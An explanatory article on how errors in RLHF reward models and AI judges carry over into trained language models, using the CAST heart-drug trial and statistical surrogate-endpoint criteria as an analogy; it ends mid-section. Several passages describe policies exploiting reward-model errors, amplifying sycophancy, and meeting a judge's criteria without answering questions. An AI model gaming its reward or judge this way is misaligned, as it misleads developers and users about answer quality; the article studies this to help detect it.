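# How errors in learned reward models carry over into the policies trained on them

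## How human judgement becomes a training signal, and where error enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can read two replies and pick the better one. Developers collect many of these choices, fit a statistical model, called a reward model, that gives any reply a score, and then train the language model to write replies that score highly. They use the reward model because people are too slow and too expensive to read every reply the language model produces during training.

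Training therefore optimizes a stand-in for human judgement. Medicine has long used similar stand-ins, called surrogate endpoints, which doctors measure instead of the outcome of interest because they are cheaper or faster to observe.

The true reward r*(x, y) is the human judgement that training should serve, written as a number for response y to prompt x. The learned reward r̂(x, y) is the score that replaces it, and the reward error is e = r̂ − r*. The policy π is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy π0 is the same model before this stage of training. The effect on users depends on how much of e carries over into π.

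### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and its three steps are still the textbook version. First, about 40 contractors wrote example replies, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them to produce the reference policy. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, which gave a comparison for every pair of responses. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to adjust the policy so that its responses scored higher. The reward model was an imperfect stand-in for the contractors' judgement, but it was still very useful, as the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of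 the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The step from comparisons to scores rests on a model of paired comparison that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either one. A gap of 1 means that raters pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Fitting it means making the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected))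 over the dataset. Because this expression depends only on the gap between scores, adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well.

In the last step the policy maximises

E_π[r̂(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π0).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference π0. It is the average of log(π/π0) over responses sampled from the policy. The KL weight β sets how much is subtracted from the reward per unit of divergence, so a small β means strong optimisation. Some papers write β for the inverse, in which case a large β means strong optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit overoptimisation, the stage of training at which the learned reward still rises while the true reward falls.

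This objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, let π_r be the policy proportional to π0·exp(r/β), and let Z be the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one. A line of algebra turns the objective into β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π = π_r and negative otherwise. The best policy is therefore

π_r(y | x) ∝ π0(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β).

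At its optimum, training multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. PPO only approximates this optimum, so the formula describes the direction of training better than it describes the result of a particular run.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves the same formula for the reward in terms of the optimal policy. This gives r = β·log(π/π0) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy directly to the human choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The learned reward and its error are still present, implicit in the policy's probabilities.

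A developer can also use the reward model to select responses without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-N selection, the reference policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. N sets the strength of optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the attainable reward grows with the number of human comparisons in the same way under best-of-N as under the exponential formula above.

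An AI judge can serve as the scorer in place of a model fitted to human comparisons. The judge is a language model that scores or compares responses according to written instructions, often a list of criteria. Judges now do much of the labelling that contractors did for InstructGPT. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) give the typical reason in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. The true reward may be a physician's review of a drafted clinical note, which is too expensive to get for every draft.

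### Where error enters

Errors can enter through the rater, the label, the fitted reward model, and the shift from the responses people labelled to those the new policy writes.

Raters do not always agree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched a public preference dataset for cases in which one annotator had scored the same exchange more than once. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a stock greeting. People can also be inconsistent when judging answers to their own queries. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged such answers twice, three days apart, and favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

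Inconsistency of this sort would average out over many labels if it had no direction, but in a second dataset, of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap may arise because scattered answers on a bounded scale pull an average towards the middle, but the reward model would still learn the lower average. Whether such filtering produces a better reward model remains untested. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that raters who work under the same stressful conditions might all shift the same way, an error that averaging would not remove. They propose a test but have not measured the effect.

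A label records little of the judgement behind it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and comforting to another. Each can apply their own meaning with perfect consistency. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors had not written most of the prompts they judged, so they had to guess what the user wanted. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement has no right answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of open reward models, concludes that some preferences stay ill-defined even under a structured annotation protocol, and expresses doubt that a single reward model could capture the whole range.

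AI judges agree with one another more often than human annotators do, but they can agree because they share a mistake. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automated preference labelling, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples and AI judges on more than 90%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a clear example of a shared mistake. Participants compared answers that drew on stored personal information about them with answers that did not. Among pairs with a strong preference, they chose the personalised answer 45% of the time, while an AI judge chose it 67% of the time and a Skywork reward model with access to the same information chose it 81% of the time. The pairs came from a screened set in which personalisation made a large difference, so the gap may be smaller in everyday use. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes human data as "high-noise/low-bias" and synthetic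 preference data as the reverse. Statisticians would also distinguish random error from differential error, whose size or direction depends on which policy is being measured.

Fitting the reward model adds further error. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons from four fifths of their labellers, the models predicted those labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining labellers' choices 69.6% of the time. A deeper problem, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution*, is that many reward functions explain the same preference data. If good answers in the data also tend to be long, a reward for quality and a reward for length fit about equally well, and more data of the same kind does not separate them.

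A reward model that fits the raters' preferences perfectly can also inherit their bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) compared responses that endorse a user's false belief with responses that correct it. They proved that, when the Bradley–Terry model fits the population's preferences exactly, the learned reward favours agreement on average if and only if the raters' log-odds of preferring the agreeing response are positive on average. A simple majority preferring agreement is not enough, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement. The researchers also generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions with a mistaken hint from the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the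 prompts.

The last weak point appears only once policy training starts. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model were between responses from the supervised models, but the reward model then had to score responses from a policy that PPO kept changing. Coverage is how well the labelled responses represent those that the trained policy will produce. Lamparth and colleagues describe the result of poor coverage as a gap between measurement and optimisation, in which developers check the reward on one distribution of responses and the policy exploits it on another. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a judge that scores typical outputs correctly but overrates a few rare ones. A sample of typical outputs will seldom contain the rare ones, but training against the judge pushes the policy towards them. Developers can collect fresh comparisons on the current policy and refit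 the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues partly did, but every round requires new labels and a new training run.

### How the error reaches the policy

Wherever it came from, the error acts on the policy through a single formula. Let π* be the ideal policy, the one that training would reach with the true reward, and let π̂ be the policy that it reaches with the learned one. Putting r̂ = r* + e into the optimum gives

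π̂ ∝ π0·exp(r*/β)·exp(e/β) ∝ π*·exp(e/β).

The trained policy is the ideal policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its error divided by β. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, that response's probability relative to a correctly scored one rises by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25.

A developer will usually want to know what this does to some visible feature of the responses. Let φ be any number one can compute from a response, such as its length or a 1 for flattery and a 0 for none. The reweighting shifts its average by exactly

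E_π̂[φ] − E_π*[φ] = Cov_π*(φ, exp(e/β)) / E_π*[exp(e/β)],

where the subscript means that the averages run over responses from the ideal policy. When e/β is small, exp(e/β) is close to 1 + e/β, and the shift simplifies to

Cov_π*(φ, e)/β.

Flattery increases if the responses that the reward model overrates tend to be flattering, even if no rater approved of flattery as such. Shapira and colleagues proved the corresponding identity with the reference policy in place of π* and the whole learned reward in place of e. Their identity gives the total change from training, while the one here gives only the part due to error. They also derived a version for best-of-N, in which a power of the response's rank among the reference policy's outputs replaces the exponential.

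The true reward r* is a feature of the response, so we can set φ = r*. The average true reward then changes by about Cov_π*(r*, e)/β, which is negative whenever the reward model overrates bad responses more than good ones.

There is also a formula for the damage to the whole objective, true reward minus the KL price. The algebra behind the optimum shows that π̂ falls short of π* by exactly β·KL(π̂‖π*). Dandapanthula and colleagues rewrite this shortfall as an integral:

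loss = (1/β)·∫₀¹ (1 − t)·Var_t(e) dt.

Here Var_t is the variance of the error under the policy trained on the reward r̂ − t·e, which slides from the learned reward at t = 0 to the true reward at t = 1. If the variance hardly changes along the way, it comes out of the integral, the remaining factor is one half, and the loss is about

Var(e)/(2β).

Doubling every error doubles the approximate shift in a feature but quadruples this loss. The two results are compatible because π* maximizes the objective, so small movements away from π* reduce it only slightly. At first, a lower KL penalty nearly offsets the loss in true reward. The variance also includes error with no pattern, which has almost no covariance with length, flattery or quality. Such error still moves the policy towards whichever responses happened to score too high, which increases the KL penalty without improving true reward.

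A constant error in the reward model does not change the optimal policy. If the reward model scores every response to a prompt 3 points too high, the factor exp(3/β) multiplies all of them and disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Both the covariance and the variance are zero. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because the policy chooses among responses to one prompt at a time. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. An error of scale does change the policy. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but doubles all the gaps trains the policy as if β were half its intended value.

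### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the reference policy produces with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two are good and have a true reward of 1; the third is bad and has a true reward of 0. The reward model gives them 1, 1.2 and 1.5, so its errors are 0, 0.2 and 1.5. The largest error is on the response that the reference policy produces least often.

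| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| True reward, β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Learned reward, β = 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| True reward, β = 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| Learned reward, β = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Stronger optimisation improves the policy under the true reward, but under the learned reward it leaves the policy worse than it was before training. A developer who watched only the learned reward would see steady progress, as its average rises from 1.11 before training to 1.14 at β = 1 and 1.25 at β = 0.25.

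In this example, the approximations become less accurate as optimisation gets stronger. At β = 10, where optimisation is weak, the covariance formula predicts that the error reduces true reward by 0.012, close to the exact figure of 0.013. At β = 1 it predicts a loss of 0.05, but the exact loss is 0.11. At β = 0.25 it predicts 0.01, but the exact loss is 0.37. The variance formula also underestimates the loss in the objective at β = 0.25, predicting 0.03 when the exact loss is 0.42.

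Both simple formulas fail here because e/β is no longer small. For the third response at β = 0.25 it equals 6, and the approximation replaces exp(6), about 403, with 1 + 6 = 7. The ideal policy also writes the third response only 0.2% of the time, so an average taken under that policy barely reflects its error, even though the trained policy writes it more than a third of the time. The integral remains exact because it also includes the variance under the policies in between, with the most weight near the trained one. The simple formulas are safe when the errors vary by much less than β across all the responses that either policy might write. A few rare responses with very large errors are enough to make them inaccurate. Shapira and colleagues show that such responses can even reverse the direction of a shift. A reward that scores correction above agreement on average can still increase agreement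 under strong optimisation if a handful of agreeing responses score extremely high.

The same problem appears sooner in best-of-N selection. The filter picks the third response whenever it is among the N candidates, so the expected true reward is 0.9 to the power N, which is 0.66 for four candidates and 0.19 for sixteen.

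## Heart-rhythm drugs and the tests for a valid surrogate

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, called ventricular ectopy. Patients often do not notice these beats. Cardiologists took them seriously because, as Maloney (1989) explains in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, several studies over about ten years had found that patients with more frequent and more severe ectopy were more likely to die, even after allowing for how well the heart pumped. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats. A doctor could confirm this from a heart recording, whereas counting deaths takes a large trial and a long follow-up, so ectopy became a surrogate endpoint for death.

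The US Food and Drug Administration had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythms and for some milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also used them widely to suppress beats that seemed harmless. By April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, according to a manufacturers' estimate that Maloney cites. Nobody had shown that suppressing the beats kept these patients alive. A pilot study of about 500 patients had tested only whether a larger trial was feasible.

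### The trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began enrolling patients in June 1987. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 27 centres planned to randomise 4,400 people who had had a heart attack. Each patient first took encainide, flecainide or moricizine in an open test period. Only patients whose ectopy responded went on to the randomised comparison, in which neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug and who was taking a placebo. The drug could therefore improve the surrogate in every patient in the comparison.

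On 11 April 1989 the safety board reviewed the interim data. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs that month. In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) had died after an average follow-up of ten months.

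| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, so they did not reveal the danger. The investigators could not establish how the drugs caused the deaths. Maloney mentions two possibilities: a drug can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make a lethal rhythm more likely when the heart muscle is short of blood.

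### How a surrogate can fail

In 1996 the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four causal arrangements that make a surrogate misleading. First, the surrogate may not be on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. If damaged heart muscle causes both the extra beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place. Second, the disease may kill by several routes while the drug blocks only the one through the surrogate. Third, the drug may help by a route that doesn't involve the surrogate. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack in a way that Maloney describes as apparently unrelated to suppressing extra beats, so a trial that measured only extra beats would have undervalued them. Fourth, the drug may have effects unrelated to the disease process.

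Only one of the four arrangements, an independent harmful effect, explains why deaths rose. The other three can make a useless drug look effective or hide a good drug's benefit, but they cannot make a drug increase deaths.

### A judge that passes worse answers

The same vocabulary fits the training of language models if one treats an update to the policy as the drug.

| Clinical trial | Symbol | Training a language model |
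|---|---|---|
| Patient | | Prompt |
| Treatment (1 = drug, 0 = control) | Z | Policy (1 = after the update, 0 = before) |
| Surrogate endpoint | S | Learned reward r̂, for example an AI judge's pass or fail |
| Outcome | Y | True reward r*, for example a person's approval |
| One trial | | One update, compared with the policy it replaced |

Suppose an update raises the share of replies that pass an AI judge from 50% to 80%. The developer also asks people whether they approve of the replies.

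| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that pass | 50% | 80% |
| Approval of replies that pass | 90% | 65% |
| Approval of replies that fail | 40% | 20% |
| Approval of all replies | 65% | 56% |

The overall approval rate is a weighted average, 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% before the update and 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 20% = 56% after it. People approve of passing replies more often than failing ones both times, by 50 percentage points before the update and 45 after. The update raises the judge's pass rate by 30 points, yet people approve of fewer replies. This could happen if the new policy has learned to meet the judge's listed criteria without answering the question. Many poor replies would then pass, and the few that still fail would be worse than the old failures.

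Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this pattern the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate is positively related to the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. In their definition the relation is causal, meaning that improving the surrogate would itself improve the outcome on average. The judge example requires only a weaker, statistical relation, in which people approve more often of the replies that pass.

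Checking how often the judge agrees with the person, the usual test, would hardly have revealed the problem. Their verdicts match on 75% of replies before the update and 68% after it. The direction of the judge's mistakes changed much more, from mostly too harsh to mostly too lenient. If a pass and an approval each count as 1, the average reward error e = r̂ − r* rises 39 points, from −0.15 to +0.24. Since r* = r̂ − e, the 30-point gain in learned reward minus the 39-point rise in error gives the 9-point fall in approval. A constant error would have cancelled out, but this error is differential, meaning that it depends on which policy wrote the reply.

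### Criteria for a single trial

Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition in 1989. A surrogate is valid if testing whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out the four conditions that Prentice used to check this. The treatment must affect the surrogate, it must affect the outcome, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and

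P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

The equation means that, once one knows the surrogate, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. To see why this matters, write the approval rate under either policy as

P(Y = 1 | Z) = Σ_s P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z)·P(S = s | Z).

If the first factor is the same for both policies, an update can change approval only by changing how many replies get each score. With a pass-or-fail judge, the change in approval then equals the change in pass rate multiplied by the difference in approval between passed and failed replies. Both quantities are positive here, so approval would have to rise.

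The update violates Prentice's equation because approval of passed replies falls from 90% to 65% and approval of failed replies falls from 40% to 20%. At the old approval rates, the 30-point rise in the pass rate would have raised overall approval by 0.30 × (90 − 40) = 15 points. The declines within the two groups lower it by 0.80 × 25 + 0.20 × 20 = 24 points, so overall approval falls by 9 points.

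Prentice's equation gives less protection when the surrogate has more than two values. Suppose people approve of 20%, 70% and 80% of replies with scores of 0, 1 and 2, whichever policy wrote them. The old policy always scores 1. The new one scores 0 on 45% of prompts and 2 on 55%. The average score rises from 1 to 1.1 while approval falls from 70% to 53%, even though a higher score always means higher approval. Buyse and Molenberghs give a related example with three surrogate levels. All the conditions on the surrogate hold and the treatment shifts the surrogate substantially, yet the outcome rate is 56% in both arms.

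The equation is also hard to verify. Buyse and Molenberghs applied it to a trial of interferon-α in 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. They used the loss of two lines on an eye chart at six months as a surrogate for the loss of three lines at one year. Interferon was harmful, roughly doubling the odds of both. After adjustment for the surrogate, the odds ratio for the outcome was 1.44, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.34). But a non-significant result from 190 patients is weak evidence that the remaining effect is zero. The check also requires data on the outcome, which investigators hoped to avoid collecting by using a surrogate.

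Validating a surrogate is also harder when other factors affect both the surrogate and the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is different from setting that value by experiment. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) give a model where this matters in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*. The treatment raises the surrogate by 1 in every patient, and each unit of the surrogate raises the outcome by 1, but the treatment also directly lowers the outcome by 2, so every patient ends up worse off by 1. Prentice's equation still holds because a hidden factor that raises the surrogate and lowers the outcome exactly masks the direct effect in the data.

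In 1992 Laurence Freedman and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no condition with a proportion. Let b be the treatment's effect on the outcome and b_S the effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate. The proportion explained is

PE = 1 − b_S/b.

The proportion explained (PE) equals 1 when no treatment effect remains after adjusting for the surrogate. Freedman and colleagues wanted its lower confidence limit to exceed a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75. In the eye trial the estimate was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated that ten times as many patients with the same pattern would have narrowed the interval to between 0.22 and 0.75. PE is imprecise because it divides by b, the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, and investigators use surrogates when they cannot measure b precisely.

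PE is not a proportion either, since it can be negative or greater than 1. For the judge, a linear regression on equal numbers of replies from the two policies gives a remaining effect of about −23 points, against a total effect of −9, so PE is about −1.6. Buyse and Molenberghs show that, for standardised and normally distributed measurements, PE mixes the relative effect, RE = b/a, where a is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, with the association between surrogate and outcome among patients on the same treatment. They recommend reporting both.

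In the eye trial, the association was strong, but the relative effect was estimated imprecisely. Patients who had lost two lines at six months had 18.5 times the odds of losing three at one year, with a confidence interval from 8.9 to 38.8. The relative effect was 0.94, with an interval from 0.20 to 3.15. In the judge example, passing multiplies the odds of approval by 13.5 before the update and by 7.4 after it, but the relative effect is −9/30 = −0.3. A developer who measured only the association would not know that the relative effect was negative.

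Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin took a different approach in 2002. They considered the two values that a patient's surrogate would take, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it, and likewise the outcomes Y(0) and Y(1). Their criterion, principal surrogacy, concerns the patients whose surrogate would be the same either way:

P(Y(1) | S(0) = S(1) = s) = P(Y(0) | S(0) = S(1) = s) for every s.

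For a surrogate to be valid, a treatment that does not change a patient's surrogate value must not change the patient's outcome either. Frangakis and Rubin called this property causal necessity. It is hard to check in medicine because each patient receives only one of the treatments, so investigators never see both surrogate values. Developers of language models can check it more easily because they can run both policies on the same prompt and score both replies. Sampling adds some noise, since a policy can answer the same prompt differently each time.

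An update can be harmful even when the verdict is a perfect principal surrogate. Suppose the update in the example never turns a pass into a fail. Then 50% of prompts pass under both policies, 20% fail under both, and 30% go from fail to pass. Approval could stay at 90% for the prompts that always pass and at 20% for those that always fail, while falling from 53% to 23% for those that switched. These figures reproduce every percentage in the table. Principal surrogacy holds because it places no condition on the prompts whose verdict changed, and approval fell only on those prompts. Ma and colleagues cite a more general result by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim that a principal surrogate need not predict the treatment's effect on the outcome.

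### Evidence from many trials

A single trial gives one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome, and we can't tell from that pair whether the two effects will be related in the same way for the next treatment. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, review statisticians' methods for combining trials. The central one, which Buyse, Molenberghs and others published in 2000, separates two kinds of surrogacy.

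Individual-level surrogacy is about patients. Its measure, R²_indiv, is the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome after removing the effects of treatment and trial. Trial-level surrogacy is about treatments: across many interventions, effects on the surrogate predict effects on the true outcome. If a_i and b_i are the true effects in trial i on the surrogate and the outcome, its simplest measure is

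R²_trial = Corr(a_i, b_i)².

A value of 1 means the outcome effects lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against the surrogate effects. A value of 0 means a linear prediction from the surrogate effect is no better than guessing the average outcome effect.

Neither kind of surrogacy implies the other. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves that Prentice's conditions can hold exactly within every intervention while effects on the surrogate are independent of effects on the outcome. It also proves that the two effects can be identical in every intervention while Prentice's conditions fail in all of them. For the first result, suppose passing predicts approval in half of all updates and disapproval in the other half. A higher pass rate can then accompany higher or lower approval, depending on the update. For the second, suppose each update changes the pass rate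 and the approval rate by the same amount, but whether a reply passes is unrelated to whether it is approved. The judge then can't help choose between two replies, but comparing pass rates correctly identifies which of two policies has the higher approval rate.

Most checks on AI judges measure agreement on individual replies, which corresponds to individual-level surrogacy. Weir and Taylor quote guidance from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence that warns against relying on patient-level association alone, especially when it comes from a single trial. Using a judge's score to decide whether to deploy an update requires trial-level surrogacy, which Schultzberg shows how to estimate from noisy records of past AI updates.

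Estimating R²_trial requires many trials that measured both endpoints, and the result applies only to treatments like those in the collection. Schultzberg points out that R²_trial also does not measure the direction or scale of the relationship. It can be high even when the slope is negative, in which case a developer should prefer updates that lower the score. There is also no obvious value at which a surrogate becomes good enough. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care uses fixed cut-offs, but Weir and Taylor argue that context must matter too.

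Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse offered a more practical measure in 2006, the surrogate threshold effect. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can predict a benefit on the outcome with confidence. Suppose that, over many past updates, each point on the pass rate brought half a point of approval, and that the actual effects scattered around this line with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the line itself is known precisely, the 95% prediction interval for an update that gains a points is

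0.5a ± 1.96 × 2.

Its lower end reaches zero at a = 7.8, so the threshold is 7.8 points. The measure is easy to use, but it has every weakness of the line it is based on. If the surrogate is poor, the scatter is wide and the threshold may be larger than any treatment can reach. If a new treatment is unlike the old ones, passing the threshold is little evidence that it works. The update in the example gained 30 points, nearly four times the threshold. The line would have predicted that approval would rise by between 11 and 19 points, but approval fell by 9.

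Economists face a similar problem when they want to know a programme's effect on earnings decades later. Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several short-term measurements into a surrogate index, the expected outcome given all of them:

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

Here S can contain many surrogates, and X describes the person before treatment. Researchers estimate h from older data that include the outcome, then compute its average in the treated and untreated groups of a new experiment. The difference between the two averages is the estimated effect of the treatment on the outcome. For a language model, S could contain the scores of several judges, and X could be the topic of the prompt.

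The method has two main requirements besides a randomised experiment. Prentice's equation must hold for the whole set of surrogates given X, and the relation between surrogates and outcome must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment. More surrogates make the first requirement more plausible, since a second judge may catch what the first one misses, but they do not guarantee that the relation stays the same. An index built from the old policy's replies would count each pass as 0.9 and each fail as 0.4, and would predict approval of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% after the update, compared with a true figure of 56%.

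### Conditions that rule out the paradox

None of these criteria is designed to get the direction of an effect right in every case. Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox can occur under Prentice's criterion, under principal surrogacy, and even with what Steffen Lauritzen called a strong surrogate, which carries the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. They defined a consistent surrogate as one that avoids the paradox, and worked out when a strong surrogate is consistent.

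Tyler VanderWeele gave more general conditions in 2013, which do not require the whole effect to go through the surrogate. Let w stand for all the common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Ma and colleagues state the conditions as follows:

- E[Y | Z = z, S = s, w] never decreases when z or s increases, for any w.
- P(S > s | Z = z, w) never decreases when z increases, for any s and w.

The first condition requires that the treatment does no harm at a fixed surrogate value, and that a better surrogate never goes with a worse outcome among patients who share the same common causes. The second requires the treatment to shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards in every such group, not just raise its average. The three-score example failed the second condition because the share of replies scoring above 0 fell from 100% to 55%.

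VanderWeele also proposed three questions, listed in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, for judging the risk that a surrogate will mislead. Could the treatment directly worsen the outcome? Could a common cause explain the association between the surrogate and the outcome? Could the treatment improve the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on the surrogate? For encainide and flecainide, the obvious concern turned out to be a direct harmful effect.

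An earlier condition by Zhenguo Wu and colleagues uses no hidden variables. Let f(s, z) be the average outcome at surrogate value s under treatment z. The treatment's total effect splits into two parts:

Σ_s [f(s, 1) − f(s, 0)]·P(S = s | Z = 1) + Σ_s f(s, 0)·[P(S = s | Z = 1) − P(S = s | Z = 0)].

The first sum cannot be negative if f(s, 1) ≥ f(s, 0) for every s. The second cannot be negative if f(s, 0) rises with s and the treatment shifts the surrogate's distribution upwards. In the judge example, the first sum is −24 points and the second is +15.

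These conditions are hard to establish for a new treatment. Computing f(s, 1) requires outcomes from people who have received the treatment. For the same reason, a developer has to either label some of the updated policy's replies or assume that they are no worse than old replies with the same score. VanderWeele's conditions also require accounting for the common causes. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes alternatives that investigators can test because they involve only observed data.

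A surrogate can correctly predict that a treatment helps on average even when the treatment harms some patients. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, improving the surrogate harms nobody, and the average outcome improves by 3 percentage points, yet 23.5% of patients do worse. The case also satisfies Prentice's equation. Similarly, an update could improve approval overall while worsening the replies to one kind of prompt, so a developer who cares about the users who send those prompts needs separate figures for them.

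### Limits of the analogy

Ectopy is an event in the body that might itself cause death, but a judge's score does not cause a person's approval, so in Fleming and DeMets's terms the score is always off the causal path. The judge and the person read the same text, and each measures it. Changing a fail to a pass in the records would not change the text or the person's opinion. It therefore makes little literal sense to ask how much of an update's effect on approval passes through the score, or what would happen if one set the score by experiment.

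The statistical part of the criteria still applies. Prentice's equation implies that

E[r* | r̂ = s, π] = E[r* | r̂ = s, π0] for every score s,

so replies with the same score should be equally good on average, whichever policy wrote them. People can check this by labelling a sample of the new policy's replies, which is how one tests whether a calibrated judge transfers. Trial-level surrogacy carries over most easily, because it compares effects on two measurements and does not require one of them to cause the other.

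The other difference is that the surrogate shapes the policy but not the drug. Encainide is a fixed molecule, and measuring ectopy does not change what it does. A policy changes throughout training in whatever direction raises the learned reward, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish gains in r* from gains in e. A drug would score well because of a flaw in the surrogate only by accident, whereas training finds such flaws and makes the overrated replies more common.

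Medicine has a mild form of this search. Companies can screen compounds for their effect on a surrogate, and the heart trial kept only the patients whose ectopy a drug had suppressed. But the trial's selection was among a few existing drugs, whereas policy training adjusts the policy in many small steps, each guided by the surrogate.

The search makes past updates a less reliable guide to the next one. Suppose a developer measures R²_trial on updates trained with a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference. A smaller β then takes the policy to responses that were rare in all the earlier comparisons, so the assumption that old and new updates belong to the same class becomes hard to defend. In the earlier example with three responses, lowering β made the least common response the most common, even though the reward model stayed the same.

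## An AI judge of customer-support replies: how measurement error distorts a comparison

A team that wants to rely on a judge's score has to learn from past updates how gains in the score relate to gains for users, and it can only estimate both. Schultzberg, of Spotify, gives the example of a customer-support agent run by a language model. An AI judge reads a sample of the agent's replies and decides whether each one resolves the customer's request correctly under the company's rules. The company wants to raise the resolution rate, the share of problems that stay solved, with no hand-off to a human and no second contact within seven days. For every past change to the agent, such as a new prompt or model, the team recorded how much the judge's pass rate moved. It also ran an A/B test, which randomly assigned customers to the old or new version, and recorded how much the resolution rate moved.

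Both records contain sampling error because the judge read a limited number of replies and the A/B test included a limited number of customers. Errors-in-variables theory is the branch of statistics that deals with relationships between imperfectly measured quantities.

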